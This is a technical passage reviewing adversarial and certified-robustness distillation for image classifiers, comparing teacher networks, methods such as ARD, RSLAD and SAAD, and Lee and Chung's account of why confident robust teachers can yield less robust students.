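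The results on CIFAR-10 fit this reasoning. The teacher, a ResNet110, had an average certified radius of 0.550, counting misclassified images as zero. Students with three newer architectures reached 0.558, 0.554 and 0.564. The same architectures trained directly with SmoothMix, the teacher's training method, reached 0.516, 0.551 and 0.538. Distillation took 3.4 to 4.8 hours per student, compared with 15 to 45 hours for direct training. The robustness also persisted over three successive rounds of distillation, with each student teaching the next and radii of 0.558, 0.570 and 0.559.

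A teacher's weakness passes on just as reliably. The table shows average certified radii on ImageNet, with ResNet18 teachers and ResNet50 students.

| Teacher's training method | Teacher | Student | ResNet50 trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 0.684 | 0.820 |
| MACER | 0.574 | 0.576 | 0.653 |
| SmoothMix | 0.653 | 0.661 | 0.799 |

In a test on 500 images, the students were almost exactly as robust as their teachers, even though a ResNet50 can be much more robust. On CIFAR-10, a teacher trained with a different kind of certified method had a radius of only 0.064, and its student had a radius of 0.065.

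These radii aren't comparable with the per-pixel budgets. An average radius of 0.55 on CIFAR-10 guarantees protection against changes of only about 2.5/255 to each colour value if all 3,072 values can change at once, because the radius limits the combined size of the changes.

### Methods from 2026

Recent methods that train for certificates go further than copying outputs on clean images, but they also bring attacked images back into training.

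De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, distills the teacher's features from just before the last layer into the student. The student is trained for deterministic certificates using interval bounds, which track the lowest and highest values each activation could take within the perturbation budget. Training also pulls the student's features on attacked images, and the bounds on those features, toward the teacher's features on the clean image. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this raised certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%, clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 69.03% to 70.62%. At 8/255, only clean accuracy clearly improved.

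The student did not inherit its certified robustness from the teacher. At 2/255, the teacher kept 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the verifier could certify only 1.2% of a sample of 500 images. The student's figures were 70.71% and 64.4%. The teacher supplied better features, and the student's own training made its robustness provable. Teachers with ordinary training gave worse results, so the teacher's robustness matters.

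*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* uses only the teacher's probabilities on clean images, which it trains the student to reproduce on attacked ones, and adds interval bounds separately. In the same set-up, this beat feature matching by up to 5.40 points of certified accuracy. It also preserved more of the teacher's robustness than distilling on clean images did. Features may therefore matter most when the student is not trained on attacked images, because they supply information that the outputs on clean images lack.

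*Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) distils from two teachers to improve the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. It cites B-MTARD, an earlier two-teacher framework, as evidence that complementary teachers can help a student balance the two better.

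## Why more robust teachers can give less robust students

In adversarial distillation, the student learns from a robust teacher while also training directly to resist attacks. Surprisingly, the most robust teacher often leaves the student less robust than a network of the same size trained without a teacher.

### Distilling on attacked images

Goldblum and colleagues proposed the method in the same paper as their clean-input experiments. The student minimises

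$$\alpha\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(\mathrm{softmax}\big(T(x)/\tau\big)\,\Big\|\,\mathrm{softmax}\big(S(x+\delta)/\tau\big)\Big) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,S(x)\big), \qquad \delta = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{CE}\big(y,S(x+\delta)\big)$$

For each batch of images, PGD attacks the current student, taking ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255 to raise its loss on the true label. Training then moves the student's output on the attacked image towards the teacher's output on the clean image. The only change from ordinary distillation is the perturbation δ added to the student's input.

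The table shows MobileNetV2 students on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-input distillation, robust ResNet18 teacher | 76.86% | 38.21% |
| Adversarial training, no teacher | 80.50% | 46.90% |
| Adversarial distillation, ordinary ResNet18 teacher | 84.18% | 44.61% |
| Adversarial distillation, robust ResNet18 teacher | 79.47% | 50.22% |

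Adversarial distillation beat clean-input distillation by 12 points and also beat the robust teacher, which scored 44.46%. But most of the student's robustness came from training on adversarial examples, since a student trained this way with an ordinary, non-robust teacher reached 44.61%. The robust teacher added only 3.3 points to what the small network achieved with adversarial training alone.

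A student can be more robust than its teacher because the loss uses the teacher's answers only on clean inputs. The student learns to keep those answers under attack, and it may do this better than the teacher does.

The method also worked where clean-input distillation had failed. On CIFAR-100, with a 7% weight on the true labels, a MobileNetV2 student reached 27.64% robust accuracy, close to its WideResNet teacher's 28.36% and well above the 22.80% from adversarial training. The method took as long as adversarial training. A faster version, which reuses each gradient calculation for both the attack and the weight update, took no longer than clean-input distillation. With the TRADES WideResNet as teacher, the faster version gave 37.07% robust accuracy, about 15 points more than clean-input distillation had.

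### Later variants

Later methods changed how PGD attacks the student, what the student learns to match, or both.

| Method | What the attack maximises | What the student matches on the attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| ARD (2019), Goldblum and colleagues' method | Student's loss on the true label | Teacher's output on the clean image |
| RSLAD (2021) | Gap between the student's output and the teacher's clean output | Teacher's output on the clean image |
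| IAD (2021) | As in ARD | Teacher's clean output if the teacher handles the attacked image well, otherwise more of the student's own clean output |
| AKD (2022) | As in ARD | A mixture of the true label and the teacher's output on the attacked image |
| AdaAD (2023) | Gap between the two networks' outputs on the attacked image | Teacher's output on the attacked image |
| IGDM (2025) | As in AdaAD | Another method's target, plus the change in the teacher's output between x − δ and x + δ |

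RSLAD also replaces the true label with the teacher's output in the clean part of the loss, so the student never uses labels. IGDM's extra term is a cheap form of gradient matching. For a small δ,

$$T(x+\delta)-T(x-\delta) \approx 2\,\delta^\top\nabla T(x)$$

so matching this difference matches the teacher's slope in the direction of the attack, without computing its input gradient as Shao and colleagues' method does.

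*Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, in which Zi, Zhao and colleagues introduced RSLAD, tested how much the teacher's outputs matter. They trained a ResNet-18 with their loss and three kinds of soft target. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 51.49% with a robust teacher's outputs, 47.88% with smoothed labels and 42.87% with an ordinary network's outputs. A robust teacher's outputs therefore contain something useful beyond softness, as Seguin and colleagues also found with clean inputs.

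### Robust saturation

Zi and colleagues then distilled six teachers of increasing size into a ResNet-18. The student's robustness rose with the teacher's up to a WideResNet-34-10, which is about four and a half times the student's size, and then fell. They called this robust saturation and suggested that the larger teachers had become too complex for the student to learn from. This capacity gap became the standard explanation.

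Their experiment couldn't separate the effect of teacher size from that of training method. They had trained the teachers up to the WideResNet-34-10 themselves with TRADES, but took the two larger ones from another group's work. The student's robustness began to fall at the point where the training method changed.

Hongsin Lee and Hye Won Chung tested the explanation more widely in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*. They took 15 CIFAR-10 teachers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defended models by AutoAttack accuracy, and distilled each into a ResNet-18 with six methods. The table shows the RSLAD results for four of the teachers, each named after the first author of the paper that introduced it. Overfitting is how many percentage points the student's PGD accuracy on test images fell between its best epoch and its last.

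| Teacher | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, AutoAttack | Overfitting | Variance | Transferable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, WideResNet-34-10 | 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.15 | 0.0059 | 0.981 |
| Rebuffi, WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.20 | 0.0267 | 0.677 |
| Bartoldson, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 44.07% | 5.44 | 0.0834 | 0.199 |
| Gowal, WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% | 41.08% | 7.01 | 0.3058 | 0.149 |

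Bartoldson's network was the most robust of the 15 teachers, and *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung's 2026 follow-up, still treats it as the state of the art. Yet its student scored 8 points below the student of Chen's much less robust network. A ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and no teacher scored 46.46%, higher than the students of either Bartoldson's or Gowal's network. The choice of distillation method made less difference than the choice of teacher. Across all six methods, students of Bartoldson's network scored between 41.7% and 44.8%, and students of Chen's between 50.6% and 53.5%.

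Teacher size doesn't explain these results. Four of the 15 teachers are WideResNet-28-10s with 36.5 million weights each, and their students scored 41.08%, 42.28%, 49.07% and 49.56% with RSLAD. Another teacher is a ResNet-18, the same architecture as the student, and its student scored only 45.33%. Across all 15 teachers, the correlation between the AutoAttack accuracy of the teacher and that of its RSLAD student works out at about −0.2.

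### Whether attacks on the student affect the teacher

The last column of the table predicts the student's robustness much better, with a correlation of about 0.9 across the same 15 teachers. It measures transfer from student to teacher, the opposite direction from Ojha and colleagues' fooling rates. Let δ_S be the perturbation that attacks the student, δ_T the one that attacks the teacher, and T(·) the teacher's class probabilities. Lee and Chung count a training image as transferable if

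$$\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,T(x)\big) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,T(x+\delta_T)\big)$$

In words, the teacher's output on an image perturbed to attack the student must be closer to its output on an image perturbed to attack the teacher than to its output on the clean image.

Suppose a teacher gives a photograph a 90% probability of being a dog and 10% of being a cat, and an attack on the teacher changes these to 50% each. If an attack on the student lowers the teacher's probability for "dog" to 60%, the teacher's prediction has a divergence of 0.31 from its original prediction and 0.02 from its prediction under the direct attack, so the image counts as transferable. If the attack on the student lowers "dog" only to 85%, the divergences are 0.01 and 0.27, and the image doesn't count.

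The teacher answers "dog" in both cases, so this is not a fooling rate, although the paper's abstract describes it as the share of the student's adversarial examples that also fool the teacher. Those examples rarely fool the teacher. On training images attacked through their students, Bartoldson's network was right 98.7% of the time and Gowal's 99.4%. The teachers differ in how much their probabilities move.

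The measure also depends on the trained student, because δ_S comes from attacking it. An overfitted student may have weaknesses that don't affect its teacher, in which case poor distillation would cause the low transferable share, rather than the reverse. When Lee and Chung strengthened the attacks used to train a student of Gowal's network, the transferable share and the student's AutoAttack accuracy rose together, with a correlation of 0.94, which is consistent with either direction of causation.

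### Splitting the student's error under attack

Lee and Chung traced the failures to the teacher's confidence, which they measured by entropy. With ten classes, entropy ranges from zero, when a network puts all its probability on one class, to 2.30, when it gives each class the same probability. The teachers that produced weak students had low entropy on images attacked through the student, because they were nearly certain of the right answer.

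To find out what this does to the student, they split its average loss under attack into three terms. Let ŷ be a student's probabilities on an attacked test image. Training the student on different datasets D gives different values of ŷ. Let ȳ be their geometric mean, rescaled to sum to 1. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}(y,\hat y)\big] = \underbrace{-\sum_c y_c\log y_c}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\sum_c y_c\log\frac{y_c}{\bar y_c}}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar y\,\|\,\hat y)\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

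With ordinary labels the noise term is zero. Variance measures how much students' predictions under attack vary when only their training data differ. Suppose there are two classes, and one student gives the true class a probability of 80% while another, trained on different data, gives it 20%. The geometric mean is 0.4 for each class, which rescales to 50%. The bias is ln 2, or 0.69, and the variance is 0.22. They add up to 0.92, the average of the two students' losses.

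Lee and Chung estimated variance by splitting CIFAR-10 in half, training one student on each half, and repeating this once with a different split. In the table above, variance and overfitting rise together from Chen's network to Gowal's. Splitting the data into more parts raised all the estimates but did not change the order of the teachers.

The decomposition holds for any training method, so it cannot show why a teacher matters. In a more informative experiment with Rebuffi's network, Lee and Chung mixed increasing proportions of the true label into the teacher's outputs, and the student's variance and overfitting both rose steadily. The teacher, student and images stayed the same while the targets became more confident, so this is better evidence of cause than a comparison between teachers. However, mixing in the label also reduces the teacher's information about the wrong classes, so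 the experiment changes two things at once.

### Giving uncertain images more weight

The proposed remedy, SAAD, multiplies the distillation loss on each image by the entropy of the teacher's output on the attacked image, so images on which the teacher is almost certain contribute little to the loss. Entropy serves as a proxy for the transferable share because measuring that share directly would require a separate attack on a large teacher. Entropy identified transferable images moderately well, with an AUC of 0.77.

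Lee and Chung also give a theoretical reason for using entropy. An image is transferable when the left side of the transfer condition minus the right side is at least zero. They prove that this difference is at least H + log m, where H is the entropy of the teacher's output on the attacked image and m is the smallest class probability in T(x + δ_T). They admit that the bound is not very informative about overconfident teachers, but its limitation is broader. With C classes, H cannot exceed log C and m cannot exceed 1/C, so the bound is never above zero and can show that an image is transferable only when the teacher is completely uncertain.

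The practical gains are clearer. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy for ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Bartoldson's network | Gowal's network | Chen's larger network (WideResNet-34-20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGDM, the best earlier method | 44.94% | 44.76% | 52.55% |
| IGDM with weight averaging | – | 48.18% | – |
| SAAD | 50.34% | 50.35% | 52.69% |

The reweighting lifted the students of both confident teachers well above the 46.46% that TRADES gives without a teacher. It made almost no difference with Chen's network, which was already uncertain on most images. The reweighting raised AutoAttack accuracy from 24.81% to 27.58% on CIFAR-100 and from 22.52% to 23.42% on Tiny-ImageNet.

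Part of SAAD's gain comes from averaging the student's weights over the later epochs, a known way to reduce robust overfitting. The older methods in the main comparison don't use it. With weight averaging added, IGDM gained 3.4 points with Gowal's network as the teacher, so SAAD's weighting scheme and other changes account for about 2.2 of the 5.6 points. Even with SAAD, the student of the 73.71% teacher remained less robust than the student of Chen's 57.71% teacher.

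Another experiment suggests that the non-transferable images are not simply harmful. Lee and Chung distilled Bartoldson's network for 90 epochs, then continued on all or part of the data. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.42% after continuing on all 50,000 images, 44.00% on only the 4,839 transferable images, and 43.05% on only the other 45,161. Removing the non-transferable images should have helped if they caused most of the damage, but it didn't, although training on a tenth of the data can itself reduce robustness.

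### Images that small networks never learn to classify robustly

In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), Lee and Chung look for the cause in particular training images. For each of four architectures, they trained 20 networks with adversarial training (ten with each of two kinds) and 40 with distillation (ten from each of four teachers). They took each network at its most robust epoch and attacked the CIFAR-10 training images with 10-step PGD. An image counts as robustly unlearnable for an architecture if all 60 networks misclassified it under this attack.

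| Architecture | Wrong for all 60 networks | Right for all 60 networks |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 8,979 | 19,385 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 21,899 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 19,610 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 | 16,397 |

Lee and Chung conclude that these images depend on features that small networks cannot represent. (The paper reports the same two numbers for WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-100, so one pair was probably copied by mistake. The WideResNet-28-10 row shows the same trend.) For ResNet-18, the number also rose with the perturbation budget, from 38 at 2/255 to 642 at 4/255 and 7,865 at 10/255.

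The counts for each training method suggest another reading, which is that the large networks have few unlearnable images because the methods with confident targets got most images right, since an image counts as unlearnable only if every method fails on it. With standard adversarial training, the number of images that all ten networks got wrong fell from 13,898 for MobileNetV2 to 2,608 for WideResNet-34-10. With Chen's network as teacher, it fell only from 11,926 to 9,682, even though the largest student had the teacher's architecture. Some of the success with confident targets may be memorisation rather than better learning.

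A test with random labels supports the idea that networks memorise these images. Lee and Chung shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images and adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on the result. The network still learned the shuffled labels almost perfectly, and its robust accuracy on test images rose and fell as it had with the correct labels. When they shuffled the labels of an equal number of learnable images, robust accuracy on test images dropped sharply. The network evidently learned little that generalised from the correct labels of the unlearnable images.

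### A two-layer model

Lee and Chung then built a simple model in which they could prove what a confident teacher does. Each input has several patches, and each patch is a vector of length d. One patch holds the signal, and the others hold random noise. The label y is +1 or −1. On a learnable image the signal patch is αyu, and on an unlearnable one it is αyv, where u and v are perpendicular directions and α is the strength of the signal. The student's output simplifies to

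$$f(X) = \sum_r \sum_p \langle w_r, x_p\rangle^3, \qquad \langle w_r, v\rangle = 0 \text{ for every } r$$

where x_p is a patch and w_r is one of the student's weight vectors. The condition on the right makes the student blind to v, so it has no way to learn the signal of an unlearnable image.

Both teachers in the model are confident and correct on learnable images. On unlearnable ones, the confident teacher is right by a large margin, and the uncertain teacher outputs exactly zero, which means 50% for each class. The effect shows in the gradient of the distillation loss. Write z = y f(X) for the student's margin on the attacked image, z_T for the teacher's margin, and σ for the logistic function, which turns a margin into a probability. The loss then changes with z at the rate

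$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = \sigma(z) - \sigma(z_T)$$

The student starts with small weights and cannot detect v, so its margin on an unlearnable image is near zero and σ(z) is about ½. If the teacher is uncertain, σ(z_T) is also about ½, and the gradient vanishes. If the teacher is confident, σ(z_T) is close to 1 and the gradient is near −½, which pushes the student's margin up. The student can raise its margin only by memorising the noise in the other patches.

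The theorem makes this precise. With high probability both students learn u, and some weight vector reaches a size of at least order 1/α in that direction, ignoring logarithmic factors. They then differ as follows:

- With the uncertain teacher, every response to noise, |⟨w_r, x_p⟩|, stays at its starting scale of about σ₀σ_n√d, where σ₀ and σ_n are the sizes of the initial weights and of the noise. The error under attack on new images tends to 0 as d grows.
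- With the confident teacher, the response to noise on at least one unlearnable image reaches order 1. The error under attack on new learnable images is at least ½ − o(1), where o(1) is a quantity that tends to 0.

The second student fails because it memorised noise, and an attacker's small change to the input in the direction of that noise can outweigh the signal that the student correctly learned. The theorem also shows that distillation from the confident teacher follows almost the same gradients as adversarial training on the true labels, because a teacher that is nearly certain of the right class gives nearly the same target as the label.

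The theorem relies on assumptions that favour this result. Attacks during training can change only the signal patch, while attacks at test time can change the whole image, so training leaves the noise directions undefended. In real adversarial distillation, PGD can change every pixel during training too, which might penalise the student for relying on some of the memorised noise. Lee and Chung argue that failure even with these simplified attacks shows that the problem lies in the teacher's supervision, but their theorem doesn't cover training attacks on the whole image. The proof also allows only a few unlearnable images (at most a number proportional to log d), whereas a ResNet-18 has over 5,000.

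As more of the learnable CIFAR-10 images were replaced with unlearnable ones, up to 20%, robust accuracy on test images fell for adversarial training and for students of Gowal's network. It held steady for students of Chen's network, which never reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images.

### How much the teacher's uncertainty matters

Lee and Chung used five distillation methods to train students from two teachers. Gowal and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16 had 66.10% AutoAttack accuracy and an average entropy of 0.059 on the unlearnable images. Chen's WideResNet-34-20 was less robust, at 57.71%, and less confident, with an entropy of 1.882. Its students averaged 50.59% under AutoAttack, compared with 40.68% for students of the more robust teacher, and they scored at least 8 points higher with every method.

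About half of this gap comes from overfitting late in training. The scores are from the last epoch, when the confident teacher's students had lost an average of 7.23 points of robust accuracy since their best epoch, while the other students had lost 0.53. Adding these losses back to their final PGD accuracies of 42.46% and 54.97% gives peaks of about 49.7% and 55.5%. Stopping each student at its best epoch would therefore reduce the PGD gap from 12.5 points to about 6.

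The gap between students also varies with the perturbation budget. At 8/255, students of the four teachers in the earlier table ranked in order of their teachers' entropy, with scores from 55.47% for the student of Chen's network to 41.85% for the student of Gowal's. At 2/255, where almost no images are unlearnable, all four students scored between 79.5% and 81.4%. This supports the theory, since its mechanism depends on unlearnable images, but the gap could also have shrunk because robust overfitting is milder at small budgets.

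The entropy of a teacher's predictions on the unlearnable images could help developers choose a teacher, because they can measure it without training a student. A single adversarially trained reference network is enough to identify these images approximately. Across 19 public teachers, this entropy had a correlation above 0.9 with the student's robust accuracy, whereas the teacher's AutoAttack accuracy did not predict it.

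### Capacity or confidence

Lee and Chung present their account as an alternative to the capacity gap, but the two-layer model contains one too. The confident teacher uses the feature v, which the student cannot represent. The uncertain teacher suits the student because it doesn't use v either. Their account still improves on the older explanation because it identifies which images the gap affects and explains why a large teacher can be a good one if it is unsure about them.

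Experiments with teachers and students of the same architecture suggest that a teacher's confidence matters even without a capacity gap. Lee and Chung adversarially trained a ResNet-18 and distilled two of its checkpoints into new ResNet-18s. The checkpoint from its most robust epoch reduced overfitting in the student, and the one from the last epoch made it worse. In *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness*, the early-stopped teachers that produced the most robust students were also ResNet-18s, as were the students. Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard suggested that teachers trained for longer are too confident and have begun to memorise their training images. A teacher that has done so will be confident on the hard images whatever its size.

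The correlations across public teachers are weaker evidence of causation than their size suggests. The 19 teachers are not independent, since several come from the same research group and share a training recipe. Chen's networks, the best teachers, came from a method that trains on softened labels. Gowal's, among the worst, trained on about 100 million extra images from a generative model, while their students had only the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. Entropy may therefore partly be a marker of the teacher's training method. Lee and Chung also do not compare entropy on the unlearnable images with entropy on all the training images, which would show whether the unlearnable ones deserve special attention.

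The direct interventions are more convincing. Adding the true label to one teacher's outputs increased overfitting, and adding unlearnable images hurt the students of a confident teacher but not those of an uncertain one. Neither paper reports the sharper test of softening a single confident teacher's outputs while keeping its ranking of the classes. The temperature in ARD doesn't do this, because it divides the logits of both teacher and student, so a student that matches its teacher ends up just as confident.

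### Could the same account explain clean-input distillation?

The part about confidence carries over easily. Some robust teachers likely passed on so little robustness through clean images for the same reason, as their outputs were almost the same as the labels. With attacked images, learning from such outputs amounts to adversarial training. A ResNet-18 scored 40.85% under AutoAttack after standard adversarial training without a teacher, and students of Gowal's WideResNet-28-10 scored between 40.57% and 44.76% with the six earlier methods.

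The part of the explanation about unlearnable images probably does not apply to students that train only on clean images. Images become unlearnable because of attacks, and hardly any were still unlearnable for a ResNet-18 when the attack budget was 2/255. A student trained on clean images can fit almost all of them without memorising noise.

The teacher's mistakes also seem to matter when distilling on clean inputs but not in adversarial distillation. With clean inputs, Seguin and colleagues removed their student's remaining robustness by correcting the teacher's errors. When Lee and Chung made a similar correction to the outputs of Gowal's network during adversarial distillation, the student's AutoAttack accuracy fell only from 50.35% to 50.07%. But Seguin and colleagues' teacher had far more mistakes to correct than Gowal's, so the two corrections are hard to compare.

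If confidence is what matters in both settings, the same teachers should do well in both, so Chen's networks should pass on far more robustness through clean images than Bartoldson's or Gowal's, even though all of them are more robust than the ResNet18 that did best in Goldblum and colleagues' clean-input experiments.
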